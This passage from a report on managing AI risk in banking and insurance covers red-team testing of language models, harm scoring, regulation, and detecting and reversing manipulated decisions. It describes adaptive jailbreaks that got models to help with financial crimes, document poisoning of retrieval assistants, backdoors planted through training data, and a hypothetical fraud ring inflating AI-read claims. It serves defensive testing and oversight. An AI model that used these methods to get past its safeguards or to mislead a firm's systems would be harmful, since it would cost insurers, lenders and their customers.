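The plan also needs harmless cases, including awkward ones such as an expensive but genuine repair or an estimate with an unusual layout. Without them, a chain that refers every claim to a handler would get a perfect score. If the chain refers 50 of 1,000 genuine claims, the referral rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. On 60,000 claims a year, that is between 2,200 and 3,800 referrals, which is precise enough to plan staffing.

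### Letting the attackers adapt

Real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, so testers should be able to as well. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, measured how much changing approach matters. They sent language models 989 requests for help with financial misconduct such as insurance fraud and money laundering. Whenever a model resisted, a second model wrote a new request based on the conversation and on comments from three AI judges about why the attempt had failed. An attack counted as successful when at least two judges found that the answer gave usable help. The table shows four of the nine models. A score further below zero means more harm.

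| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within five rounds | Risk-adjusted score after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 95.9% | −0.266 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 80.1% | −0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.9% | 98.3% | −0.321 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 98.6% | −0.363 |

A firm that tested each model with a single attempt would have preferred the Nemotron model to Qwen3-30B-A3B. But after five rounds, Qwen3-30B-A3B resisted about a fifth of the requests and the Nemotron model only 4%.

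These rates are weak evidence of how a bank's own assistant would perform. The researchers instructed every model to play an expert who explains financial crimes frankly, which no bank would do. They tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest ones, and judged only what the models wrote, without simulating any transfers of money. The experiment also does not isolate the benefit of adapting. If each attempt had an independent 53.3% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97.8% of the time, slightly more than the 95.9% that the adaptive attacker reached. To separate the effect of adapting from that of repeated attempts, a firm could give one group of testers feedback after each failure and have another group make the same number of attempts without it.

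At the insurer, the testers should know which checks exist and learn which ones stopped them. The plan should set a limit on hours and attempts, so that nobody stops as soon as the results look good. After the insurer fixes a weakness, the testers should look for new ways around the fix, because repeating the old attack only confirms that it no longer works.

### Weighing successes by the harm they do

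An attack success rate counts a 100-euro overpayment and a 2,400-euro one equally. Dimino and colleagues address this problem with their Risk-Adjusted Harm Score. With the settings they chose, one answer scores

0.5a − 0.5h × w × (1 − 0.2d) − 0.1e

Here, h is the share of the three judges who found the answer harmful, and w is the average severity those judges gave it, with low counted as 1/3, medium as 2/3 and high as 1. The term d is the share who saw a legal or ethical disclaimer, and a is the share who saw a refusal with safe guidance. The last term, e, measures disagreement between the judges from 0 to 1. The model's score is the average over all requests.

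| Verdict of all three judges | Successful attack? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, high severity | Yes | −0.50 |
| Harmful, high severity, with a disclaimer | Yes | −0.40 |
| Harmful, low severity | Yes | −0.17 |
| Plain refusal | No | 0 |
| Refusal with safe guidance | No | +0.50 |

The score adds useful information when almost every attack succeeds. The attack success rate ended above 95% for both the Nemotron and Olmo models, but the Olmo model's answers were considerably more harmful on this scale.

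Dimino and colleagues' averages give little support to their further conclusion that later rounds produced more severe answers. For the Nemotron model, the success rate rose by 42.6 percentage points while the score fell by 0.055, or about 0.13 per additional success. If failed attempts scored around zero, first-attempt successes had lowered the score by about 0.40 each, so the attacks that needed more rounds seem to have produced milder answers.

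The score would need changes before a firm could apply it to payments. One severe failure and one refusal with safe guidance average to zero, the same as two plain refusals, yet only the first model has done any damage. A disclaimer doesn't reduce the loss from a transfer either. For the claims chain, the insurer can simply use euros:

average loss per attempt = total overpayment ÷ number of attempts

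Suppose testers make 200 attempts on each of two versions of the chain. In version A, 20 attempts succeed and cost the insurer 100 euros each. In version B, four succeed and cost 2,000 euros each. Version A has the higher success rate, 10% compared with 2%, but its average loss per attempt is 10 euros, compared with 40 euros for version B. The insurer should also report the largest single loss, because it can be far above the average. Harms without a clear price, such as leaked medical records or a wrongly refused claim, should be counted separately.

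### How many attempts are enough

The lowest success rate in FinVault was 6.7% per attack, against Claude-Haiku-4.5. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 50% (1 − 0.933^10).

The true success rate can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, roughly 3 ÷ n. The last column shows what that rate would mean if criminals made 100 attempts.

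| Test attempts, none successful | True rate could still be | Chance of at least one success in 100 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

These limits for the whole test hold only if attackers choose channels in the same proportions as the testers. If the testers divide 300 attempts equally among five channels, each channel gets 60, and even if no attempt in a channel succeeds, the true success rate there could be almost 5%. Attackers will concentrate on the weakest channel, so the insurer should report each channel's results separately.

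All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Testers commonly write a few basic attacks and generate variations of each. With 30 basic attacks in ten variations each, and a correlation of 0.5 between variations of the same attack, 300 attempts provide about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent ones. The upper limit is then above 5% instead of 1%. More variations of the same attacks would barely lower the limit, so testers would do better to write new basic attacks.

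Dependence between attempts can also make repeated attacks less effective than the formula predicts. FinVault tried eight techniques on each weakness. If attempts were independent, a 6.7% success rate per attempt would mean that at least one technique exploited 43% of the weaknesses in Claude-Haiku-4.5, but the actual figure was 26%. Several techniques worked on some weaknesses, while none worked on others. A criminal who repeats a failed attack on a robust process may therefore never succeed.

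Once a method works, a criminal will reuse it, so the insurer should estimate how many claims the criminal could submit before someone notices and multiply that number by the loss per claim.

A new model version, instruction, data source, or person or system using the output can change the success rate, so the insurer should repeat the relevant part of the test after each such change.

### Guidance for US banks

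US bank regulators revised their approach twice in 2026. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped model validation at American banks since 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 describes sound practice as testing a model on data from outside its development sample, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, monitoring it in use and having independent experts challenge it. Banks should also validate vendors' models, even if the code is secret. Like model validation in general, these practices are weak against manipulated inputs.

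The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Its definition of a model also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. If a bank ran a chain like the motor insurer's, the guidance would cover neither the language model that reads the invoice nor the rule that pays amounts below 2,500 euros, although together they decide the payment. It would cover a conventional credit-scoring model. The agencies leave the choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover to the bank's own risk management.

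Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following SR 26-2, but they may still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So a bank can skip a recommended validation step, but it can't use the guidance as a defence if skipping it leads to unsafe lending. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

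On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) filled part of the gap by announcing a framework for the agency's examiners. It uses "super intelligence" as the new official term for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. In it, the OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. This is consistent with mapping a chain by what each output triggers.

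Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank may weigh for each use, including whether it can reverse a decision and how much access the system has. For more consequential uses, a bank may also test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system. Although the firm stresses that the framework sets no enforceable requirements and creates no new expectations for banks, they can learn from it what examiners may ask about.

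Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that routine bank examinations now include questions about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches. Regulators also ask whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), though this rests on unnamed sources. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank with a record of tests by channel, including the failures and repairs, could answer such questions better than one with only a policy document.

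### The EU AI Act

The EU has chosen binding law, the AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. This can happen, for example, when an insurer feeds paid claims back into its training data.

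The law names the attacks but doesn't set a maximum success rate or a number of test attempts, or specify what "where appropriate" means for a particular lender. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change through deliberate attacks or ordinary causes, and that either can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. A bank that has tested only for ordinary changes in its customers therefore still has to test for deliberate attacks.

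In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. Company credit scoring and motor insurance are not on the list, so Article 15 would not apply to the motor insurer's claims component. The component still comes under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. That law requires yearly tests of systems behind critical functions, and firms selected by their supervisors must also undergo simulated attacks on live systems at least every three years. In August 2025, EIOPA published a non-binding opinion on governing insurance AI outside the high-risk list.

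The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved their start from August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and did not suspend duties that already applied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the dates:

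| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, including large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring and life and health insurance |
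| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

As of December 2026, a bank has about a year before Article 15 applies to its credit scoring, and it may have to prepare without detailed instructions. A developer that follows the EU's official technical standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

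Article 15 applies mainly to the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider. If a bank buys the model, the vendor is usually the provider, and the bank must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

### Who answers for a decision based on someone else's score

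Lenders often base decisions on a score that another company calculated, which raises the question of who must explain and correct the result. The EU Court of Justice addressed this question in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and demanded that it delete incorrect data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

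EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the credit agency would owe people no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

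An agency in that position may produce the score only if the person has explicitly consented, a contract requires it, or a law with suitable safeguards permits it. People scored under consent or a contract can ask for human review, give their view and contest the result.

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", but in the German case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A lender can measure its own dependence on a score by counting how often staff override it. If they override it in two of 1,000 cases, the lender would struggle to argue that they decide independently. The same reasoning may apply to an insurer that automatically rejects claims based on an outside vendor's fraud score, though the case concerned only credit.

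After the ruling, the lender still answers to its supervisor for its lending and must still treat its customers lawfully. If an attacker corrupts the agency's data, people who were wrongly scored can use the ruling to challenge the agency, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the agency or the lender bears the financial loss. The contract between the two companies should settle that and require the agency to report corrupted scores promptly.

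### The UK, Singapore and US insurance regulators

British regulators have so far relied mostly on general rules. In 2025, the FCA said it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would use existing ones on customer outcomes and the personal accountability of senior managers. Since May 2024, the PRA has applied model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Dimino and colleagues note that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026 and recommended AI-specific stress tests. These would examine how firms cope with a market shock caused by AI, so they wouldn't replace a firm's own test attacks on its claims or lending chain. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England is also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

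The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. Unlike SR 26-2, the proposal explicitly includes generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls. The reliance rating would reveal chains in which nobody reviews the output.

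US states regulate insurance individually. Their joint body, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half of the states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for managing AI that includes testing and covers systems bought from vendors. Regulators can ask for the documents during an examination. The bulletin is mainly meant to prevent inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory decisions, so an insurer could satisfy much of it without testing whether a claimant can manipulate a payment.

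### Binding rules or flexible guidance

One argument for flexible testing requirements is that AI changes quickly. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) explains that regulators consider definitive guidance on generative and agentic AI impractical for this reason, though banks must still deal with the risks. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. Regulators wrote SR 11-7 for statistical models that give the same answer every time, and applying it rigidly to language models slowed careful adoption, according to the American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A fixed testing rule could have a similar effect by making firms run the prescribed attacks long after criminals had switched to others.

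Europe's experience also shows how hard it is to specify what a binding duty requires in practice, since most of the technical standards are still missing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, attributes the delay to the AI Act demanding too much of high-risk systems and argues that the 2026 amendments only bought time.

Supporters of binding rules worry about what happens in the meantime. The American Banker article accepts that regulators were right to remove guidance that didn't fit, but objects that they didn't replace it. It warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents, so the bank has to guess what will satisfy them. The OCC's later framework gives those banks more guidance but isn't binding. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite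 direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee is asking regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

Another argument for binding rules is that most UK firms rely mainly on their suppliers' own assurances, and a small bank has little power to demand test results from a large AI company. Unlike guidance to the bank, a law that applies to the supplier can change that. The AI Act is such a law for high-risk systems, but it will not cover the tools that read motor claims or supplier invoices.

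Much of the disagreement depends on what the rule would regulate. Attack methods change every few months, so a law that prescribes particular tests would soon be out of date. Limits on actions stay useful much longer, as pre-trade controls in securities markets have. A similar rule could require an independent check or a cap for automated payments above a certain amount, and leave testing methods to guidance that supervisors update. Supervisors would also have to check that firms don't set the limits as loosely as Citigroup did.

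## Detecting, stopping and reversing wrong decisions

Some manipulated cases will get past every output check, so a firm also needs ways to detect them afterwards, prevent more and repair the damage.

Suppose a fraud ring submits 200 claims to the motor insurer over 20 weeks, spread across 25 garages. Each car has 900 euros of real damage, but altered photos cause the AI component to list undamaged parts as broken, which raises the claim to 2,300 euros. The repair catalogue prices those parts correctly, and every garage stays under its monthly cap. The insurer overpays 1,400 euros per claim, or 280,000 euros in total.

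### Why average accuracy looks normal

Over a year with 60,000 automatic payments, the ring's claims raise the average payment from 900 euros to about 905. If the component's normal error rate on claims is 1%, they raise it to 1.33%.

The insurer can't observe that small rise directly, because it learns the true damage only for the claims it audits. If it audits 1,200 claims a year, it would normally find about 12 errors, and about 16 in the year of the attack. Even without an attack, it would find 16 or more by chance in about one year in six.

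The size and direction of the errors are more informative than their number. The 12 ordinary errors roughly cancel out, while the four from the ring are all overpayments of 1,400 euros. The insurer should therefore track the net overpayment in its audits as well as the number of errors.

### Signals in smaller groups

A targeted attack is easier to see in the group it affects than in overall figures. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applications, and a broker who sends 1% of them finds a way to get all of its applications approved. The lender's overall approval rate rises only to 60.4%, but the broker's rate rises from 60% to 100%. The lender can track rates by broker, product and model version, and an insurer can do the same by garage, bank account and type of damage.

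The drawback is false alarms. The ring raises claims from each of its 25 garages from about 8 to 16 over the 20 weeks. If claims also double by chance at 1% of the other 2,975 garages, the insurer gets about 30 false alarms along with the 25 real ones. A second characteristic can shorten the list. For example, if the ring's customers all bought their policies shortly before their accidents, staff can start with the garages with many new policyholders.

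When an assistant answers from documents, an answer that depends on one new document is the warning sign. The lender can log what the assistant read for each answer and have staff check any recent document that changed an answer. It can also ask the assistant the same set of questions every morning and compare the answers with confirmed ones, though this test covers only the questions in the set. If the assistant's answer for the mortgage limit changes overnight from 40% to 55% and nobody approved a new policy, staff can investigate before an underwriter uses the new figure.

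### What random audits catch

Random audits don't depend on guessing which group the attacker will use. Suppose the insurer can afford to audit only 2% of its automatic payments, which is where the 1,200 audits come from, instead of the 5% assumed in an earlier example. If auditors recognise every inflated claim they open, the chance of catching at least one of n inflated claims at audit rate a is

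1 − (1 − a)^n

If auditors have a 2% chance of catching each overpaid claim (a) and there are 200 such claims (n), the chance that they catch at least one is 98%. On average, the first catch comes only after 1 ÷ a, or 50, claims, when the insurer has overpaid 70,000 euros. Half the time, the auditors catch one by the 35th claim, but one time in 20 they need about 150 claims or more, by which point the insurer has overpaid about 210,000 euros or more.

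Auditors won't recognise every inflated claim they open. If they recognise a share d of them, a × d replaces a in the formula. The last two columns assume that the ring continues until someone catches a claim.

| Claims audited | Inflated claims recognised when audited | Chance of catching at least one of 200 | Average number of claims until the first catch | Overpayment by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
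| 2% | 100% | 98% | 50 | 70,000 euros |
| 2% | 50% | 87% | 100 | 140,000 euros |
| 2% | 25% | 63% | 200 | 280,000 euros |
| 5% | 100% | Over 99.9% | 20 | 28,000 euros |
| 5% | 50% | 99% | 40 | 56,000 euros |

Experts in an earlier experiment caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI's work, so the 50% rows are not especially pessimistic. An auditor whose only evidence of the damage is the altered photos might recognise none of the ring's claims as fraudulent.

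Audit delays also increase the loss. If the auditors work three weeks behind, the ring gets another 30 claims paid, with 42,000 euros in overpayments, before they open the claim that exposes it.

The insurer can improve its odds of catching the ring without more staff by auditing more of the claims that would pay an attacker most. Suppose 6,000 of the 60,000 payments are above 2,000 euros. Auditing 10% of those and about 1% of the rest still takes 1,200 audits, but auditors now first catch the ring after 10 of its claims on average, if they recognise every fraudulent claim they audit. A ring that learns the rule can stay below 2,000 euros, but it then earns less per claim.

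One inflated claim looks like one dishonest customer, so the insurer should always check all recent claims from the same garage and bank account when it confirms an overpayment. In this case it would find about seven more claims at that garage, enough to show that the problem is organised.

### Containing the attack

Once staff suspect an attack, they must decide how much of the automatic process to stop. The table uses the cost given earlier of 20 euros per manual review and assumes that 50,000 of the 60,000 automatic payments are above 300 euros.

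| Fallback | What can still go wrong | Extra cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers review claims from the 25 suspected garages | The ring moves to other garages | About 60 euros a day |
| Software pays only claims below 300 euros | Small inflated claims still pass | About 2,700 euros a day |
| Handlers review every claim | Handlers miss good forgeries, especially in a hurry | About 3,300 euros a day |

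The ring costs the insurer about 2,000 euros a day, so a full stop would cost more than the known loss. But on the first day nobody knows whether the ring uses other garages or whether other criminals have found the same weakness. A reasonable response is to send claims from the suspected garages to handlers immediately and lower the payment limit for everyone else for a few days while staff look for more cases.

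A longer stop to automatic payments creates a backlog that costs more than the reviews themselves. Suppose the handlers can decide 130 claims a day and normally receive 110. If every claim goes to them, they receive 274 a day, so the queue grows by 144 a day. After ten days, 1,440 customers are waiting. Once automatic payments resume, the handlers can work through only 20 claims from the backlog each day, so clearing it takes another 72 days.

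The fallback must not depend on input the attacker controls. Pricing every claim from the catalogue would not stop this ring, and an earlier version of the component would probably misread the same photos.

Staff should also keep recent payments from entering the training store as correct examples, and warn every other team that uses the amounts. Before they delete a false document or replace a model, they should save a copy of it and the logs, which they'll need to find the cause.

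Stopping automatic payments should be easier than restarting them. The insurer can let the claims manager on duty switch them off alone, at any hour, and require approval from both the claims and risk departments to switch them back on. If the manager needs a director's consent to stop payments, the ring has more time to collect them while the manager tries to reach the director. The duty manager should also practise switching payments off, since a fallback that nobody has used may fail when it is needed.

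### Tracing a bad answer to its document

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the lender has to find the document that caused it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which they describe as the first system for this task. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

1. It fetches the documents closest to the question, using the assistant's own retriever.
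2. A language model judges whether each document pushes towards the reported answer.
3. It sets aside the documents that do and fetches the next closest.
4. It stops when it has found as many harmless documents as the assistant normally reads.

In the earlier mortgage example, the assistant reads three documents and answers 55% because of the attacker's memo. RAGForensics would set aside the memo, keep the mortgage policy and the training guide, fetch the personal loan policy as a replacement, and then stop.

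The researchers tested the system on three public question sets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination of question set and attack, and normally five planted texts per question. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones.

They also tried simpler methods. The table shows the share of planted texts that each method missed when the attacker used PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever.

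| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Asking the assistant which texts it used | 19.4% | 22.5% | 33.3% |
| Flagging texts with unusual wording | 100% | 45.6% | 56.4% |

Asking the assistant for its sources, probably the first thing a firm would try, left between a fifth and a third of the planted texts in the library.

In further tests, the attacker knew how RAGForensics works and tried to make the planted texts look harmless, but the system still missed at most 4.7% of them. Later that year, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), written by many of the same researchers, reported that RAGForensics fails when a planted text disguises its connection to the false answer. Their newer system, RAGOrigin, gives the assistant batches of documents in order of similarity to the question and checks which batches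 reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each document in those batches on its similarity to the question and its influence on the answer. The researchers tested RAGOrigin with 15 attacks on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy throughout.

Both systems need someone to notice the wrong answer first, and both assume the report is honest. RAGForensics instructs its language model to ignore whether the reported answer is true, so if an attacker reported the correct limit of 40% as an error, the system would flag the mortgage policy and the training guide. The credit policy team should therefore confirm that an answer is wrong before anyone starts a trace, and check each flagged document before removing it.

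RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers instead of one the attacker chose. Some wrong answers don't come from an attack. If the assistant repeats the error after the lender removes the flagged documents, the language model itself is probably the cause.

Another method, TRACE, looks for planted documents without needing a reported wrong answer, so it could help a firm find them before any customer complains. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), TRACE detected planted documents more accurately than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

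The system in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) logs every step while the assistant answers and, after an alarm, replays the log to find the exact passage responsible. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists tools such as ContextCite, which link an answer to the passages that support it. For each answer, the lender should store the list of documents used, the exact text the model received, and the versions of the documents and the model.

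### Restoring an earlier index or model

If the lender finds one false memo, it can delete the memo from the index. If it suspects many false documents but can't identify them all, it can restore a copy of the index from before the first one arrived and then reapply the approved changes made since. A false document copied from an outside website will return at the next update unless the lender also blocks the page.

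Restoring a model is harder because the firm has to know when the poisoning began. Suppose the insurer retrains its component every month and finds that false claims entered the training data six months ago. It has to go back six versions, to a model trained without data on the latest cars or repair prices. That model will make more ordinary errors, so the insurer should lower the automatic payment limit until it has trained a replacement.

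### Removing poisoned influence from a trained model

A trained model doesn't store each record separately. A false claim slightly shifts many of the model's parameters, and later claims shift them again, so there is no single setting to undo. *Machine unlearning* methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen records without retraining the model from scratch. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that the result should ideally match a model that never saw those records.

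Retraining from scratch is practical for many fraud and credit models because they are small. It costs far more for a large language model, and a firm that buys its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it. Retraining also works only if the firm removes enough of the false records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the records a firm misses can reintroduce the backdoor. If about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as in the experiment described earlier, an attacker who planted 400 could still succeed after the firm removed 150.

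Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method for firms that have found only some of the false records. It reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. Losing 1.41 percentage points of accuracy would give the insurer about 850 more wrong amounts a year, over four times as many as the ring caused, though most would be smaller.

The results also vary with the attack. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on an image classifier attacked with flipped labels or a backdoor, and gave each method the full list of false records. Even so, one method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 records but not when removing 5,000.

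An attacker can design false records so that the firm must retrain its model completely to remove their influence. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes how Marchant and colleagues did this by creating records that push an unlearning method's error past its permitted limit. For a small model, the insurer would do better to skip unlearning, retrain on records it has investigated, and test the new model on claims like those the ring submitted.

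### Finding every affected decision

Repairing or replacing the component doesn't correct the decisions it has already influenced. To find them, the firm needs a record of each case that shows the inputs, the component's output, the model and document versions, the rule that applied, the action that followed, and every system that received a copy.

Suppose a false headlamp price was in the insurer's parts library for six weeks. The insurer paid about 6,900 claims automatically in that time, and perhaps 2% of them, or 138, included a headlamp. If the records show which prices the component used for each claim, handlers can review those 138 for about 2,800 euros. Without those records, the insurer has to either review all 6,900 for 138,000 euros or leave some errors uncorrected.

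The firm can then run the affected cases through the repaired component and compare the new results with the old. It should use the facts and rules that applied on the day of the original decision, since a borrower's income, for example, may have changed. It should also have a person check a sample, because the repaired component may still contain the fault.

The firm should pay what it owes without waiting for complaints. Recovering overpayments requires more judgement. The insurer should pursue the ring for 1,400 euros per claim, but asking an honest customer to return 60 euros may cost more in staff time than it brings in.

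A wrongly refused loan is harder to put right. If the applicant has since borrowed 10,000 euros elsewhere for three years at an interest rate two percentage points higher, they will pay about 300 euros in extra interest. The lender can reimburse that, but it can't restore the applicant's chance to buy a house that has gone to another buyer.

Wrong entries in credit files spread further, because other firms rely on them. The lender should correct the entry at every credit bureau it reports to, ask which firms received the wrong version, and inform the customer. Other firms may already have used the wrong data by the time they hear of the error, as happened in the Equifax case. The customer needs written confirmation of the mistake to ask those firms for a new decision.

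### What a firm can undo

How much money the firm recovers depends heavily on how it paid.

| Action | How the firm can try to reverse it | What limits recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Instant payment | Ask the receiving bank to return the money | The money arrives within seconds, and the recipient can quickly move it elsewhere |
| Card payment | Dispute the payment under the card network's rules | There are deadlines, and the merchant can contest the dispute |
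| Insurance claim | Demand repayment, or deduct the amount from the garage's later invoices | The payee may have disappeared, and going to court costs money |
| Trade | Ask the exchange to cancel it, or make the opposite trade | Exchanges cancel only clear errors that firms report quickly, and the opposite trade takes place at the current price |

Instant payments are the hardest of the four to recover from a criminal. Card payments are easier to recover because the network has a dispute procedure, but that procedure was designed for problems with a purchase and won't always cover a payment that the customer's own agent made. A trading firm can nearly always close a position, but it can't choose the price. If an agent sells shares at 100 euros after a false report and the price is 103 by the time the firm buys them back, the firm loses 3 euros per share.

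An insurer can choose how it pays claims. If it uses instant transfers, it cannot stop a payment after approval, but if it sends all payments in one batch each night, staff who discover a fraud ring at noon can still remove that morning's claims. Most customers would barely notice a delay of a few hours.

### Reporting to supervisors in the EU

The firm may have to report the incident while it is still looking for the cause. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms must report major incidents that affect their computer systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the conditions. The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation, and normally meet at least two of six thresholds. These cover clients and transactions, reputation, duration (more than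 24 hours), effects in several member states, data losses, and costs and losses (above 100,000 euros). A successful break-in that could lead to data losses is enough on its own.

The ring's attack would meet the first two. The 280,000 euros count in full even if the insurer recovers some of the money, and so do the costs of overtime, forensic work and compensation to customers. The duration runs from the start of the attack, so one that stays hidden for weeks passes 24 hours before anyone notices it.

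It is less clear whether the attack is a reportable incident at all. The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) quotes DORA's definition, which covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's network and information systems. A hidden instruction that takes control of an AI component seems to fit. Altered photos that mislead the component could count as ordinary insurance fraud, just like a forged paper estimate. The insurer should agree with its supervisor on how to treat both cases before either occurs.

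The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) gives the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | What happened and how the firm discovered it |
| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification | The attacker's methods, affected processes, effects on clients and temporary measures |
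| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Root causes, repairs, losses and money recovered |

If the firm recognises only after 24 hours that the incident is major, it has four hours from then to notify the supervisor. This will often happen with manipulated models, because the first claim an auditor catches may show a loss of only 1,400 euros, and staff may need a week to connect it with the others. They should record when they connected the claims, in case the supervisor asks why the notification came late.

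The duty can still apply when an attack is split into small batches. Incidents with the same apparent root cause that occur at least twice within six months count as one major incident if together they meet the conditions. Most firms have to check for such repeated incidents every month.

Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the ESAs, the EU's banking, insurance and markets regulators. Only 10% were related to cybersecurity (ESMA, *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*), and almost a third originated with third parties such as technology suppliers. Most qualified as major because of downtime or the number of clients and transactions they affected. A manipulated model keeps running and may affect only a few hundred cases, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such attacks occur.

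The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed single entry point where a firm could file one report to satisfy several laws, including DORA and the data protection rules. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with Parliament, so for now firms must report under each law separately.

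### Reporting in the United States

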